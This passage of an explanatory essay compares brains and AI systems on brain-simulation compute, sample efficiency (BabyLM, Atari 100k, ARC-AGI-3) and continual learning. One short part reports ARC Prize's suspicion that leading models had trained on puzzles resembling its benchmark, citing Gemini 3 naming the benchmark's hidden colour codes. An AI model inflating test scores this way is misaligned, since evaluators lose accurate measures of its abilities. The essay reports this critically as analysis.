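| Hodgkin-Huxley, five compartments | about 1,500 to 6,000 | 1.3 × 10^17 to 5 × 10^17 | 130 to 500 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, 1,000 compartments | about 300,000 to 1.2 million | 3 × 10^19 to 10^20 | 30,000 to 100,000 |

These figures leave out the synapses, which often require more computation than the neurons. A conventional simulation typically updates every synapse every 0.1 milliseconds. For 10^14 synapses, that is 10^18 updates a second, so even a simulation with the simplest neurons would need a thousand or more H100s. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it. If neurons fire once a second on average, this takes ten thousand times fewer updates, although tracking the events offsets some of the saving.

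Nobody knows how detailed a simulation of the brain needs to be. This is the main reason Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for brain emulation gave a range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s for the computing power required.

### The largest simulations so far

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Slowdown against real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 82,944 processors | about 2,400 times |
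| K computer, human-scale cerebellum, 2021 | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 82,944 nodes | 578 times |
| Human-scale GPU run, 2022 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 times |
| Fugaku, mouse cortex, 2025 | nearly 10 million | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes | about 32 times |
| LineShine, human scale, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes | not reported |

In 2013 a Japanese and German team used Japan's K computer to simulate a network with about 2% as many neurons as the brain, and one second of activity took 40 minutes. Lu and colleagues simulated all 86 billion neurons in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022). When the neurons fired 7 times a second, their simulation ran 65 times slower than real time, so eight hours of activity would take about three weeks. At 30 times a second, it ran 119 times slower than real time.

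The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes the Fugaku run, which has far fewer neurons but models each in much more detail, as a tree of many compartments. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the run's estimated speed as 7.31 petaflop/s, and *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025) reports that it ran about 32 times slower than real time. If both figures describe the same run, each neuron took over 2 × 10^10 operations per simulated second. At that rate, simulating 86 billion neurons in real time would need about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is more than the 16-bit peak of Colossus 2. This is probably an overestimate, because most human neurons are in the cerebellum and many of those are small. Still, depending on the neuron model, the computing power needed can range from a handful of chips to the world's largest data centre.

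In the 2026 run that Feng and colleagues describe, most of LineShine was used to simulate simple integrate-and-fire neurons. The run sustained 24.44 petaflop/s, about 1% of the machine's Linpack speed and close to its HPCG score. HPCG is therefore a much better guide to speed on this kind of brain simulation than the headline Linpack ranking.

A team at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany also plans to simulate a human brain on the JUPITER supercomputer. Tangermann reports in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that the team has shown the machine could run a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, about the size of the human cortex. The team's leader, Markus Diesmann, expects large networks to do things that small ones can't. But Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex said that even with simulations the size of a brain, "we can't make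 simulations of the brain".

### Why a brain-sized network doesn't think

The LineShine network shows what Nowotny means. Feng and colleagues based its wiring on MRI scans, which divide the cortex into 18,432 blocks of nearly 900,000 neurons each and indicate how strongly the blocks connect. The scans can't show which neuron connects to which, so the program fills in those connections at random and draws their strengths from a bell curve. To save memory, it can discard the synapses and regenerate them from the same random seed whenever a neuron fires.

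A brain stores years of learning in the strengths of its synapses. In this network, a random-number generator set those strengths and they never change, so the network holds no knowledge and can't learn. An artificial neural network with a trillion random parameters would produce gibberish for the same reason. Feng and colleagues left out plasticity, the process by which synapses change, because they thought biologists didn't yet know enough to model it across a whole brain. The simulation is meant for studying disorders such as epilepsy, where the overall pattern of firing matters more than stored memories.

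Lu and colleagues went further and adjusted their network to match brain scans of people looking at pictures. Across the cortex, the simulated signal had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured one. That is good agreement, but each point in such a scan averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons. Many different synapse settings could produce the same average, so the match is only weak evidence that the network's settings are right.

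### Wiring, memory and communication

A connectome is a map of every neuron and synapse in a nervous system. To make one, researchers cut a preserved brain into extremely thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and use software to trace each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the software's errors. The largest human sample mapped this way is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of a brain. It holds some 16,000 cells, and people had fully checked only 104 of them in the original release, spending more than 3.5 hours on each. Checking 86 billion neurons at that rate would take about 150 million working years.

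Better software is quickly cutting the cost of reconstructing neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each neuron cost $16,500 in the first worm connectome and about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects about $1 by 2030, which would bring the cost of a human connectome to roughly $100 billion. This may be optimistic, because mammalian neurons are larger and more tangled than those of larval zebrafish. A plain wiring map also leaves out most of the molecules that determine how a synapse behaves, although one study of mouse cortex found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength.

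*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* therefore names experimental data rather than hardware as the main barrier to better brain models. Zanichelli and colleagues consider memory capacity and the links between chips more limiting than raw speed. They estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes about 10^14 FLOP/s, which one modern GPU can supply, but also 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, several times what a GPU has. Memory also largely determined how many neurons Lu and colleagues could put on each chip.

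The links are a problem because spikes are tiny messages with many destinations. In the LineShine run, each process sent messages to about 19,000 others on average, and a typical message was 357 bytes. Network links reach full speed with packets of several thousand bytes, so Feng and colleagues calculate that sending such messages one at a time would use only about 4% of a link's capacity. Their program instead bundles messages travelling the same way.

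### Flies and worms

Researchers do have the complete wiring of the adult fruit fly's brain, about 140,000 neurons. Models built on it have correctly predicted how neurons respond and what particular circuits do when a fly feeds or grooms itself. Such a model has about 1/600,000 as many neurons as the human-scale runs and fits on a single GPU, yet researchers can learn more about behaviour from it, because its connections come from a real brain. This is good evidence that wiring matters more than size, but not that anyone has copied a fly. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) cites a 2026 article in The Verge, "No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer", which disputes a claim of that kind.

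Research on the roundworm *C. elegans* suggests that knowing a brain's wiring is not enough to simulate it either. The worm has only about 300 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. Models can now reproduce its zigzag crawl, but not its full range of behaviour, which includes learning. When researchers activated neurons one by one and recorded the others, covering 23,433 pairs, the signals often didn't follow the wiring map. Neurons also influence each other through chemicals released outside synapses, which the map doesn't show.

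Another approach is to train an artificial network on recordings of brain activity instead of copying the brain's wiring. Wang and colleagues did this with 900 minutes of recordings from the mouse visual cortex, and their network could then predict how the neurons would respond to new images. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a plan to train such a model of the human brain on data collected over five years, though questions remain about whether it is feasible and useful. If it works, the model will be what Zanichelli and colleagues call a simulation, because it will match a brain's activity without copying the causes of that activity.

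### Does general AI need a copied brain?

If general AI needs a supercomputer that can simulate a human brain, it is probably a long way off. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation perhaps a few decades away.

The main reason to think general AI doesn't need a brain simulation is that developers built today's leading models without having to map any human cortex. An emulation also has to meet requirements that have little to do with intelligence. Zanichelli and colleagues discuss whether a faithful copy of a person would need the original body's hormones and limb proportions, since temperament and motor skills partly depend on them. A system that does accounts or proves theorems doesn't need to reproduce either.

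The case for including biological detail is strongest for continued learning, where AI systems are weakest. Unlike a language model's parameters, synapses keep changing during use, and chemicals such as dopamine affect when and by how much. If this difference is why machines struggle to keep learning, developers may have to borrow something from the biology. A neuron's branches may matter too, because they let one cell do calculations that would take several simple units. They are less of an obstacle, since a developer can usually add more units, though this makes the system more expensive.

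Even if the biology matters, these arguments support borrowing particular mechanisms. A developer could add a better learning rule to an artificial network without knowing how any person's 86 billion neurons connect. An exact copy of the brain would be necessary only if intelligence depended on details that nobody could identify and reproduce separately, and so far there is little evidence that it does.

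People who think general AI can do without biological mechanisms should change their minds if adding a specific one greatly improved learning with the same data and computation, and simpler methods couldn't match the improvement even in large models. But if a system without that mechanism learned new skills from as little practice as a person needs and still had them weeks later, that would be good reason to think the mechanism isn't essential. A few successes on familiar tasks wouldn't be enough, because they might result from the enormous amount of training data.

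Zador and colleagues have proposed an "embodied Turing test" that both sides could use. A virtual animal has to explore new places, respond to threats and learn tasks so well that observers can't tell its behaviour from the real animal's. Its internal workings don't count. If an ordinary artificial network passed as a mouse, it would be hard to argue that mouse-level intelligence needs a copied brain. The test is still mostly a proposal, and a failure would be harder to interpret because it wouldn't show whether the network lacked some biological mechanism or just needed more training.

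Experiments on brain models can easily mislead us about what general AI needs. Suppose a fly model stopped grooming properly when researchers removed its neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust how its circuits respond. That would show that flies use neuromodulators to groom, but not that a machine needs them, because engineers might get the same behaviour another way.

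## Do people learn from less experience than machines?

The popular claim that the brain outperforms supercomputers has its most obvious evidence in learning. A large language model trains on more text than a person could read in hundreds of lifetimes, while a six-year-old can hold a conversation after hearing a tiny fraction of that amount. Measuring sample efficiency requires both a count of the experience and a test of the skill, but popular comparisons usually give only the count.

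### The gap in words

Mordecki estimates that a person encounters roughly 10^8 to 10^9 words by adulthood, while a large model is trained on about 10^13 words or tokens. (A token is a word or part of one, and four tokens make about three English words.) By those figures, the model gets 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language. Michael Frank, a developmental psychologist at Stanford, estimated the same range in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023). At 250 words a minute, reading 10^13 tokens without a break would take about 57,000 years.

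The gap has probably widened since. Alibaba said in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. Most developers of leading closed models don't publish a figure.

Frank suggests several explanations: children may already have some concepts before they learn the words for them, they see and touch what people talk about, and they learn in conversation with adults who respond to them. If these account for the whole gap, the brain needn't have a better learning method.

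The ratio also doesn't account for differences in what people and models learn. By the end of training, a large model can write in dozens of languages, program, and answer questions about tax law and organic chemistry, and no person learns all of that from 10^9 words. To find out whether people are more sample-efficient, researchers have to measure how much text a model needs to match a person at one particular skill.

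### Models trained on a child's share of text

The BabyLM Challenge, a research competition that began in 2023, does this for language. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), entrants train a model on fewer than 100 million words in the "Strict" track or fewer than 10 million in "Strict-Small". The larger limit is roughly what a child has heard by the age of 12 or 13. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains that the current rules allow ten passes through the text and do not limit computation.

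One of the main tests, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in a single point of grammar, such as "the dogs by the gate bark" and "the dogs by the gate barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Another test, EWoK, uses similar pairs to check basic knowledge of the physical and social world.

In the competition's first year, the best entries did better on its tests than models trained on trillions of words. The 2024 winner, Charpentier and Samuel's GPT-BERT, scored about 86% on BLiMP after training on 100 million words. Individual people agree with BLiMP's answers about 89% of the time. But GPT-BERT scored only about 58% on EWoK, where guessing would give 50%.

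In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2021), Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues found that language models learned most of the grammatical and semantic features they tested for from 10 to 100 million words, but needed far more text to pick up common-sense knowledge. So a language model can learn grammar from about as many words as a child hears. Models seem to need most of the remaining data to learn about the world, which children mostly learn about in other ways.

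BabyLM still gives models more advantages over children than it appears to. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39% of the text in the first edition was language a child might encounter, and the rest included Wikipedia. The models also read clean text, while an infant has to work out where each spoken word begins and ends. Models can also train on the same text ten times, whereas a child rarely hears the same conversations repeated.

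Progress in the competition has come mostly from changes to how models train. The 2025 winner of the Strict-Small track for language tasks used a method that changes which words the model has to guess as training goes on. Attempts in the first year to present easier text first, as a school would, mostly failed. The 2026 edition adds other languages, according to its call for papers, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026).

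### Can more computation replace data?

Developers have had little reason to use text sparingly, because for years the web supplied more than they had the budget to train on. A model trained on 10^13 tokens might have needed fewer if its developers had tried to save text. In the 2024 BabyLM competition, entries that used more computation generally scored higher, even though everyone had the same amount of text.

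The simplest way to use extra computation is to train a model on the same text again. Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that up to four passes are almost as good as new text, but further repetition eventually adds nothing. The model starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting other text.

In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues tested how well models could do with unlimited computation but only 200 million tokens of training data, about as much language as a teenager has encountered. To limit memorisation, they penalised large parameter values about 30 times more strongly than usual. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which cancels some of the models' individual errors. Together, these changes matched the results of ordinary training on about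 five times as much data. A single, much smaller model trained to imitate the group kept most of the benefit of averaging.

A fivefold saving is useful, but it closes less than one of the four or five orders of magnitude in Frank's gap. The estimate already assumes the recipe is run with unlimited computation, so bigger machines alone wouldn't improve on it. A better recipe might, and researchers have only recently had a commercial reason to look for one.

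### What children see

Children's other senses could explain much of the gap. Yann LeCun has made the best-known version of this argument. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves have about two million fibres in total, and if each carries one byte a second, the child has received about 1.2 × 10^14 bytes through the eyes. A model trained on 3 × 10^13 tokens, at three bytes each, has received about 9 × 10^13 bytes. The totals are roughly equal, even without counting the child's hearing and touch. In early 2024 LeCun used a data rate ten times higher for the optic nerve and a smaller training set, and calculated that the child had received 50 times as much data as the model.

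By this count, people are no more sample-efficient than machines. LeCun concludes that machines should learn from video instead of relying on text.

I think the arithmetic proves less than it seems to. 

Much of what reaches the eye is redundant, because one moment looks almost the same as the next. LeCun replies that learners need this redundancy because it lets them predict one part of a scene from another. Children who are blind from birth are a more serious problem for his argument, because they miss nearly all of those 10^14 bytes yet learn to talk and reason about as well as other children. Zheng and Meister (2025), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people's behaviour reflects only about 10 bits of information a second. That is about 72 megabytes over 16,000 hours, more than a million times less than LeCun's figure. Estimates of a child's data, like estimates of the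 brain's operations, therefore depend on what the writer decides to count.

A direct test is to train a network on what one child saw and heard. Vong, Wang and colleagues did this in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024). A boy in Australia wore a head-mounted camera for short periods between the ages of 6 and 25 months, which produced 61 hours of usable video, or about 1% of his waking hours in that period. The researchers paired about 600,000 frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances. They trained a network to give matching representations to a frame and the words spoken at the time, and different ones to frames and words that didn't go together.

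To test the network, they showed it four pictures and a word such as "ball", and checked which picture it matched to the word. It was right about 62% of the time across 22 words, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, did only slightly better on the same test. But the test pictures came from the same boy's video, and on ordinary photographs of objects against a white background, the network's score fell to about 35%.

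The experiment shows that a fairly generic network can learn some word meanings from a small sample of one child's experience, without any built-in knowledge of objects or language. But the network learned only a couple of dozen nouns, while many two-year-olds can say several hundred words and combine them. It also had transcripts instead of sound, and it couldn't point at things or ask for them. Images haven't helped much with language so far. In BabyLM's 2024 multimodal track, which provided pictures as well as text, no entry beat the organisers' baseline.

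### Two hours of Atari

Video games allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can give a person and a program the same amount of practice. In 2015, DeepMind's DQN needed 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play, to learn each Atari game. The human scores it was compared with came from a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours.

The Atari 100k benchmark limits programs to the same two hours. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), Ye and colleagues described EfficientZero, the first program to beat the human scores under that limit. Across 26 games, it averaged 194% of the tester's score, with a median of 109%. It performed about as well as DQN did after 500 times as much play. EfficientZero builds a model of how the game responds to each action and uses it to try out moves without playing them. Schwarzer and colleagues reached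 human level in 2023 without any planning, mainly by using a larger network and training it more intensively on each bit of play. A second version of EfficientZero, from 2024, raised the median to about 129%.

These programs started with no experience, whereas the tester had a lifetime of it. That makes the result more impressive, but a median near 100% still means the programs scored lower than the tester on many games. They tend to do worst on games that require a long sequence of correct actions before any reward.

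People learn new video games quickly largely because they already know much of what they need. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey and colleagues measured how much this knowledge helps. They built a simple game with ladders, keys and spikes, then redrew the objects to look unfamiliar while keeping the rules the same. Players took about two minutes to finish the original, but more than 20 to finish a version with most of the familiar visual clues removed.

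### What evolution supplies

Some of that prior knowledge comes from childhood, and some may be innate. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that clever learning doesn't explain most animal behaviour. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and a spider can hunt without practice. In his view, these animals are born with much of the necessary wiring, which evolution found over hundreds of millions of years. Training an artificial network from random parameters therefore has to do the work of both evolution and childhood, so comparing it with childhood alone is unfair.

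The size of the genome limits how much evolution can pass on. The human genome has about three billion letters, which fit into 750 megabytes. Listing the target of each of 10^14 synapses would take about 450 terabytes, or 600,000 times as much. Zador calls this the genomic bottleneck. Genes can specify general rules for wiring a brain, but not the individual connections. He thinks this limit may be why the rules work so well in situations no ancestor faced.

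Zador's argument for innate structure is stronger for walking and seeing than for most of what employers would want from general AI. Algebra and software are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. An innate grasp of objects, space and other people's intentions probably helps with both, but it can't explain all of a person's ability to learn them. The genome's 750 megabytes, most of which have nothing to do with the brain, are also very little next to 10^13 tokens of training text. If innate structure does explain the gap, it must be extremely compact, which would be encouraging for anyone trying to work out what it is.

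### Learning from examples in the prompt

An adult brings decades of experience to any new task, so the fair comparison may be with a model that has finished its training, with its 10^13 tokens counted as prior experience. Brown and colleagues showed in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) that a trained model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. For instance, GPT-3 could use made-up words sensibly in sentences when given their definitions.

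A more demanding test used Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In 2024 Google put a grammar of the language, a word list and about 400 translated sentences into the prompt of its Gemini 1.5 Pro model. The model then translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material, but it was noticeably worse at translating Kalamang into English. Other researchers later found that nearly all of the benefit in experiments like this comes from the translated examples rather than the book's explanations of grammar. So the model learned from a small sample, but perhaps not in the way a person would.

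A model loses what it learns this way when the conversation ends, unless something saves it. This is a weakness in retention rather than sample efficiency.

François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, to test this ability on its own. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A person needs about 30 seconds per puzzle. Language models that answer immediately still do badly, but models that reason at length before answering now score up to 98.5%, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

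Those scores may partly reflect practice. ARC Prize noticed that Google's Gemini 3 referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. These labels match the benchmark's colour code, but the prompt had given only numbers and never mentioned ARC. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) concludes that leading models had probably trained on large numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it.

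### How ARC-AGI-3 measures learning

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and has up to five keys, an undo button and a way to select a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers tried to avoid resemblance to existing video games. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Of the 135 games, 110 are private, and the designers made these harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

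The score depends on how many actions a player takes, so it measures experience directly. For each level, ARC Prize takes the action count, *h*, of the middle-ranked person among those who finished it. An AI system that finishes the level in *a* actions earns (*h*/*a*)². Taking twice as many actions as the person earns 25%, and taking five times as many earns 4%, at which point ARC Prize stops the run. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A system that matched people on the first three levels and then got stuck would score 40%. Taking fewer actions than the person earns a small bonus, but never enough to make up for an unfinished level.

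ARC Prize says "Humans can solve 100% of the environments". This means that at least some people can solve each game, though a typical person doesn't solve them all. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it if at least two of them finished every level. *VISTA* (2026) reports that the study's 486 participants had at most 30 minutes per game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester would score 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but we should expect an average below 100% when people who give up get no credit and the standard comes only from those who finished.

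People's attempts can be long, too. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) collected 144 successful playthroughs of the public games from 64 people who talked as they played. The playthroughs averaged about 950 actions each, although players were told that detailed talk mattered more than speed.

### From 0.5% to human level in six months

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the semi-private games, 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16% by 24 July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from ARC Prize, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September under the same kind of minimal conditions. Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness (the software that connects a model to the game).

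The two harnesses differ in what information the model keeps between moves. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, it keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses the record of the game when it gets too long. OpenAI reported in July that these two changes alone raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. Without them, the model had to work out the game again after every move and eventually lost access to its earlier moves.

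Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports objections that the 99.9% score relies on proprietary software that rival developers can't use. That is a good reason to compare companies on the Standard harness. For a comparison with people, though, 99.9% seems the fairer figure, because human testers didn't forget their reasoning after each move and neither of the software's features contains any advice about the games. Even the Standard score of 62.7% is above OpenAI's estimate for the average tester, and that estimate may overstate people's ability if it refers to the easier public games.

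With the Provider Adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after machines could finish the games. But it found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it plays about as efficiently as a person. In its notes, Astra wrote down the objects, their positions and the rules in a compact algebra of its own, then planned sequences of moves in that notation, which may explain its efficiency.

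Later results suggest that Astra isn't a fluke, though the ability is far from universal. ARC Prize's leaderboard now lists GPT-6.1 Sol at 96.37% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 72.44%. It also lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, so it probably shows each model's best result, and these figures shouldn't be compared with 62.7%. xAI's Grok 4.7 is listed at only 10.05%, despite scoring 90.2% on ARC-AGI-1. A much smaller system, described in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), scored 16.53 on the competition's hidden games using one GPU for nine hours with no internet connection. That is far above the best large model's score at launch, but the system was built for these games, so its result is weaker evidence about general learning.

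One reason to be careful with the claim that machines now learn new games from less experience than people is that the machines may have practised on similar games. Human testers had never seen an ARC-AGI-3 game, while developers had six months between its launch and Astra's release when they could have trained models on imitations. ARC Prize tries to discount such training, but it can't inspect what a company has done. Keeping the private games different from the public ones helps, and the near-perfect score would be hard to get from memorised tricks alone.

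The other is that the scoring rules count only actions in the game, so a model can reason for as long as it likes before each one. Astra's best-scoring run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per attempt plus $5 for each game they finished. Like EfficientZero, which practised in its own model of the game, Astra used less experience than people but much more computation.

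ARC-AGI-3 also doesn't test the kind of learning in which people still seem furthest ahead. Its games are short and fully predictable, and a player can take unlimited time before each move. LeCun often points out that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while companies have collected millions of miles of driving data for their autonomous cars. The teenager has also spent 17 years watching things move, so this comparison has the same flaw as the one with words. But no AI system has yet learned to drive safely from 20 hours of practice, regardless of its earlier training.

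## Can machines keep learning after they are trained, as people do?

A teenager who learns to drive this summer can still drive next summer, even after a year of learning Spanish. By themselves, language models lose what they pick up in a conversation when it ends, and training them later on new material alone usually damages what they had already learned.

Developers freeze a model's parameters (also called weights) on purpose. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes the usual cycle, in which developers test the frozen model, release it, and months later train a second version on the feedback. Because the weights don't change, the safety tests apply to the model that people use. One copy can also serve millions of users, which is much cheaper than a separate copy for each, since a trillion parameters at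 16 bits take up 2 terabytes.

Another reason, besides cost and safety, is that updating a network a little at a time as experience comes in tends to go wrong in two ways.

### Catastrophic forgetting

The better-known problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training changes a model's weights so much that they no longer suit its original job, according to IBM's *What is continual learning?* A network with only two weights can show how this happens.

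Suppose the network predicts whether a customer will like a dish. It has one weight for "spicy" and one for "noodles", both starting at zero, and its output is the sum of the weights that apply to the dish. An output of 1 means the customer likes the dish, and −1 means the customer doesn't. Training on a dish changes the weights that apply to it by equal amounts until the output is right, while a weight that doesn't apply stays the same.

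In task A, the network learns that a customer likes spicy noodles. In task B, it learns that the same customer dislikes spicy dishes without noodles.

| Training | Spicy weight | Noodle weight | Output for spicy noodles (should be 1) | Output for spicy dish without noodles (should be −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Then task B alone | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| A and B in turn, many times | −1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

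Learning task B moves the spicy weight from 0.5 to −1. Task A uses that weight too, so the network now predicts that the customer dislikes spicy noodles. The network could represent both facts, as the last row shows, but task B's training included nothing to preserve the first one. If training alternates between the tasks, the error on A halves each time training returns to it, from 1.5 to 0.75 to 0.375, and the weights converge on values that work for both.

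Large networks have billions of weights, but each weight plays a part in many tasks, so learning something new can still erase what a network already knew. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this in 1989 with a network that learned to add one to a number, then lost most of that ability while learning to add two. Jessy Lin and colleagues measured the effect in a language model in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). They taught the model new facts and then tested it on general trivia questions. Its score fell by 89% when they updated all the parameters and by 71% when they trained only a small set of added ones. When they updated only the few memory slots most specific to the new facts, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts equally well. This suggests that much of the forgetting is avoidable, at least when a model is learning a batch of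 simple facts.

### The brain's two memory systems

People forget too, but learning Spanish doesn't make them forget how to drive. The leading explanation is complementary learning systems theory, which James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly published in 1995. According to the theory, the brain has one system that learns fast and another that learns slowly, because a single system can't do both well.

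The fast system is the hippocampus, a curved structure deep in each side of the brain. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, it stores new memories in groups of neurons that overlap relatively little, so a new memory doesn't automatically overwrite an old one. In the example above, spicy noodles and the spicy dish would have separate weights. But separate memories don't show what experiences have in common. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is the slow system. It works more like an artificial network, with overlapping patterns and small adjustments, and gradually extracts general knowledge.

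Replay connects the two. During sleep and quiet rest, the hippocampus reactivates recent experiences, and the cortex learns a little from each repetition. Because the repetitions are mixed with other experience, they work like the alternating training in the last row of the table. McClelland and colleagues tested this with a network already trained on facts about several animals. When they trained it only on penguins, which are birds that swim and can't fly, it became less accurate about other animals. It learned about penguins more slowly when they were mixed in with the other animals, but it retained its earlier learning.

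The evidence from brains is fairly good. After surgeons removed most of Henry Molaison's hippocampus in 1953, he could barely form new memories of facts and events, but he kept many from his youth. In rats, hippocampal cells that fire together while the animal is on a track tend to fire together again when it sleeps afterward. Rats also learn mazes less well if researchers interrupt the bursts of activity in which most of this replay occurs. But the division isn't as neat as the original theory suggested. Molaison could still learn some motor skills, and researchers later found that the cortex can learn new facts quickly if they fit with what an animal already knows.

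Engineers have used replay for years. DeepMind's Atari-playing program, DQN, stored its past moves and trained on random samples of them. Replay is difficult for language models because developers have to keep trillions of tokens of past training text and decide how much of it to repeat.

### Networks that stop learning

The other problem is loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually gets worse at learning new things. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues reported the clearest evidence in *Nature* in 2024, following a 2023 version titled *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*. They trained an image network on a long series of tasks, each of which required it to tell a new pair of object types apart. It got 89% of the test pictures right on an early task but only 77% by the 2,000th, about as many as a simple linear network with no hidden layers.

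The researchers tested the network only on its current task, so forgetting can't explain the decline. The later tasks weren't harder either, but the network had changed. Some units had stopped responding to any input, others had become near-duplicates of each other, and the weights had grown so large that each correction made little difference.

Sutton's explanation, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, is that a network starts with random weights and training uses up the variety they provide. The team's remedy, continual backpropagation, makes the usual corrections but also restores variety by regularly replacing a few of the least useful units with new random ones. The new units' outgoing connections start at zero so that they don't disturb the output. With this change, the networks kept learning through the whole series. Another approach, in *Plastic Learning with Deep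 Fourier Features* (2024), starts from linear networks, which don't seem to lose plasticity but can learn only simple relationships. The aim is to find units that behave almost linearly without giving up the power of a deep network.

It isn't clear how much this matters for language models, which are far larger than the networks in these experiments. Developers routinely train language models in several stages, and the models still learn in the last one. The problem might appear only if a model kept learning for years, as continual learning would require.

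Sutton also considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He would give each weight its own learning rate, which the network would also learn, so that most weights barely change when a new example arrives. But Khurram Javed, his business partner and former student, says developers couldn't apply these methods to an existing model and would have to train a new one from scratch. Nobody has shown that the methods work at the scale of a leading language model. The two men have founded Oak Lab to try. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lab aims to build AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. Javed admits that a trillion parameters on that much power is impossible with current technology.

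### Long contexts and written notes

In the meantime, developers mostly avoid both problems by leaving the weights alone and keeping new information elsewhere.

One way for a model to keep learning after training is to put new material in its context window, the text it can consider at once. For each token it reads, the model calculates a set of numbers, keeps them in the chip's memory, and uses them to produce each later token. Nothing gets overwritten, and the original wording remains available. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that a million tokens can amount to days of human learning. A person would need about 50 hours to read that much.

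Six months in a job is much longer than 50 hours, and a window long enough to cover it would need a lot of memory. Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model whose design is public, stores about 0.33 megabytes per token. At that rate, a million tokens for a single user would take up about 330 gigabytes, roughly the memory of four H100s. Newer designs need less. Models also tend to become less reliable as the window fills up. Amodei thinks this happens partly because developers train models on shorter texts than the models later have to handle. He regards both the memory demand and the loss of reliability as engineering problems.

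When its context window is full, a system can summarise the contents and continue from the summary. It can also write notes to a file, or search a store of old documents and conversations and copy the relevant passages into the window. The notes last indefinitely, and people can read and correct them. Keeping a better record can help a great deal within a task, as it did on ARC-AGI-3.

But notes contain only what someone thought to write down. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes working with Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, on a hard-won improvement to a program. After summarising the session, Claude Code would often undo the improvement because the summary left out the reason for it. Patel compares teaching through notes to a saxophone class in which each student gets one attempt and is then replaced by another who has only read notes on the last one's mistakes. No student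 will play well on a first attempt, however good the notes are.

The analogy is a little unfair because a language model already knows far more about editing or accounting than a beginner knows about the saxophone. The analogy works best for skills that are hard to put into words, such as an editor's sense of what an audience enjoys.

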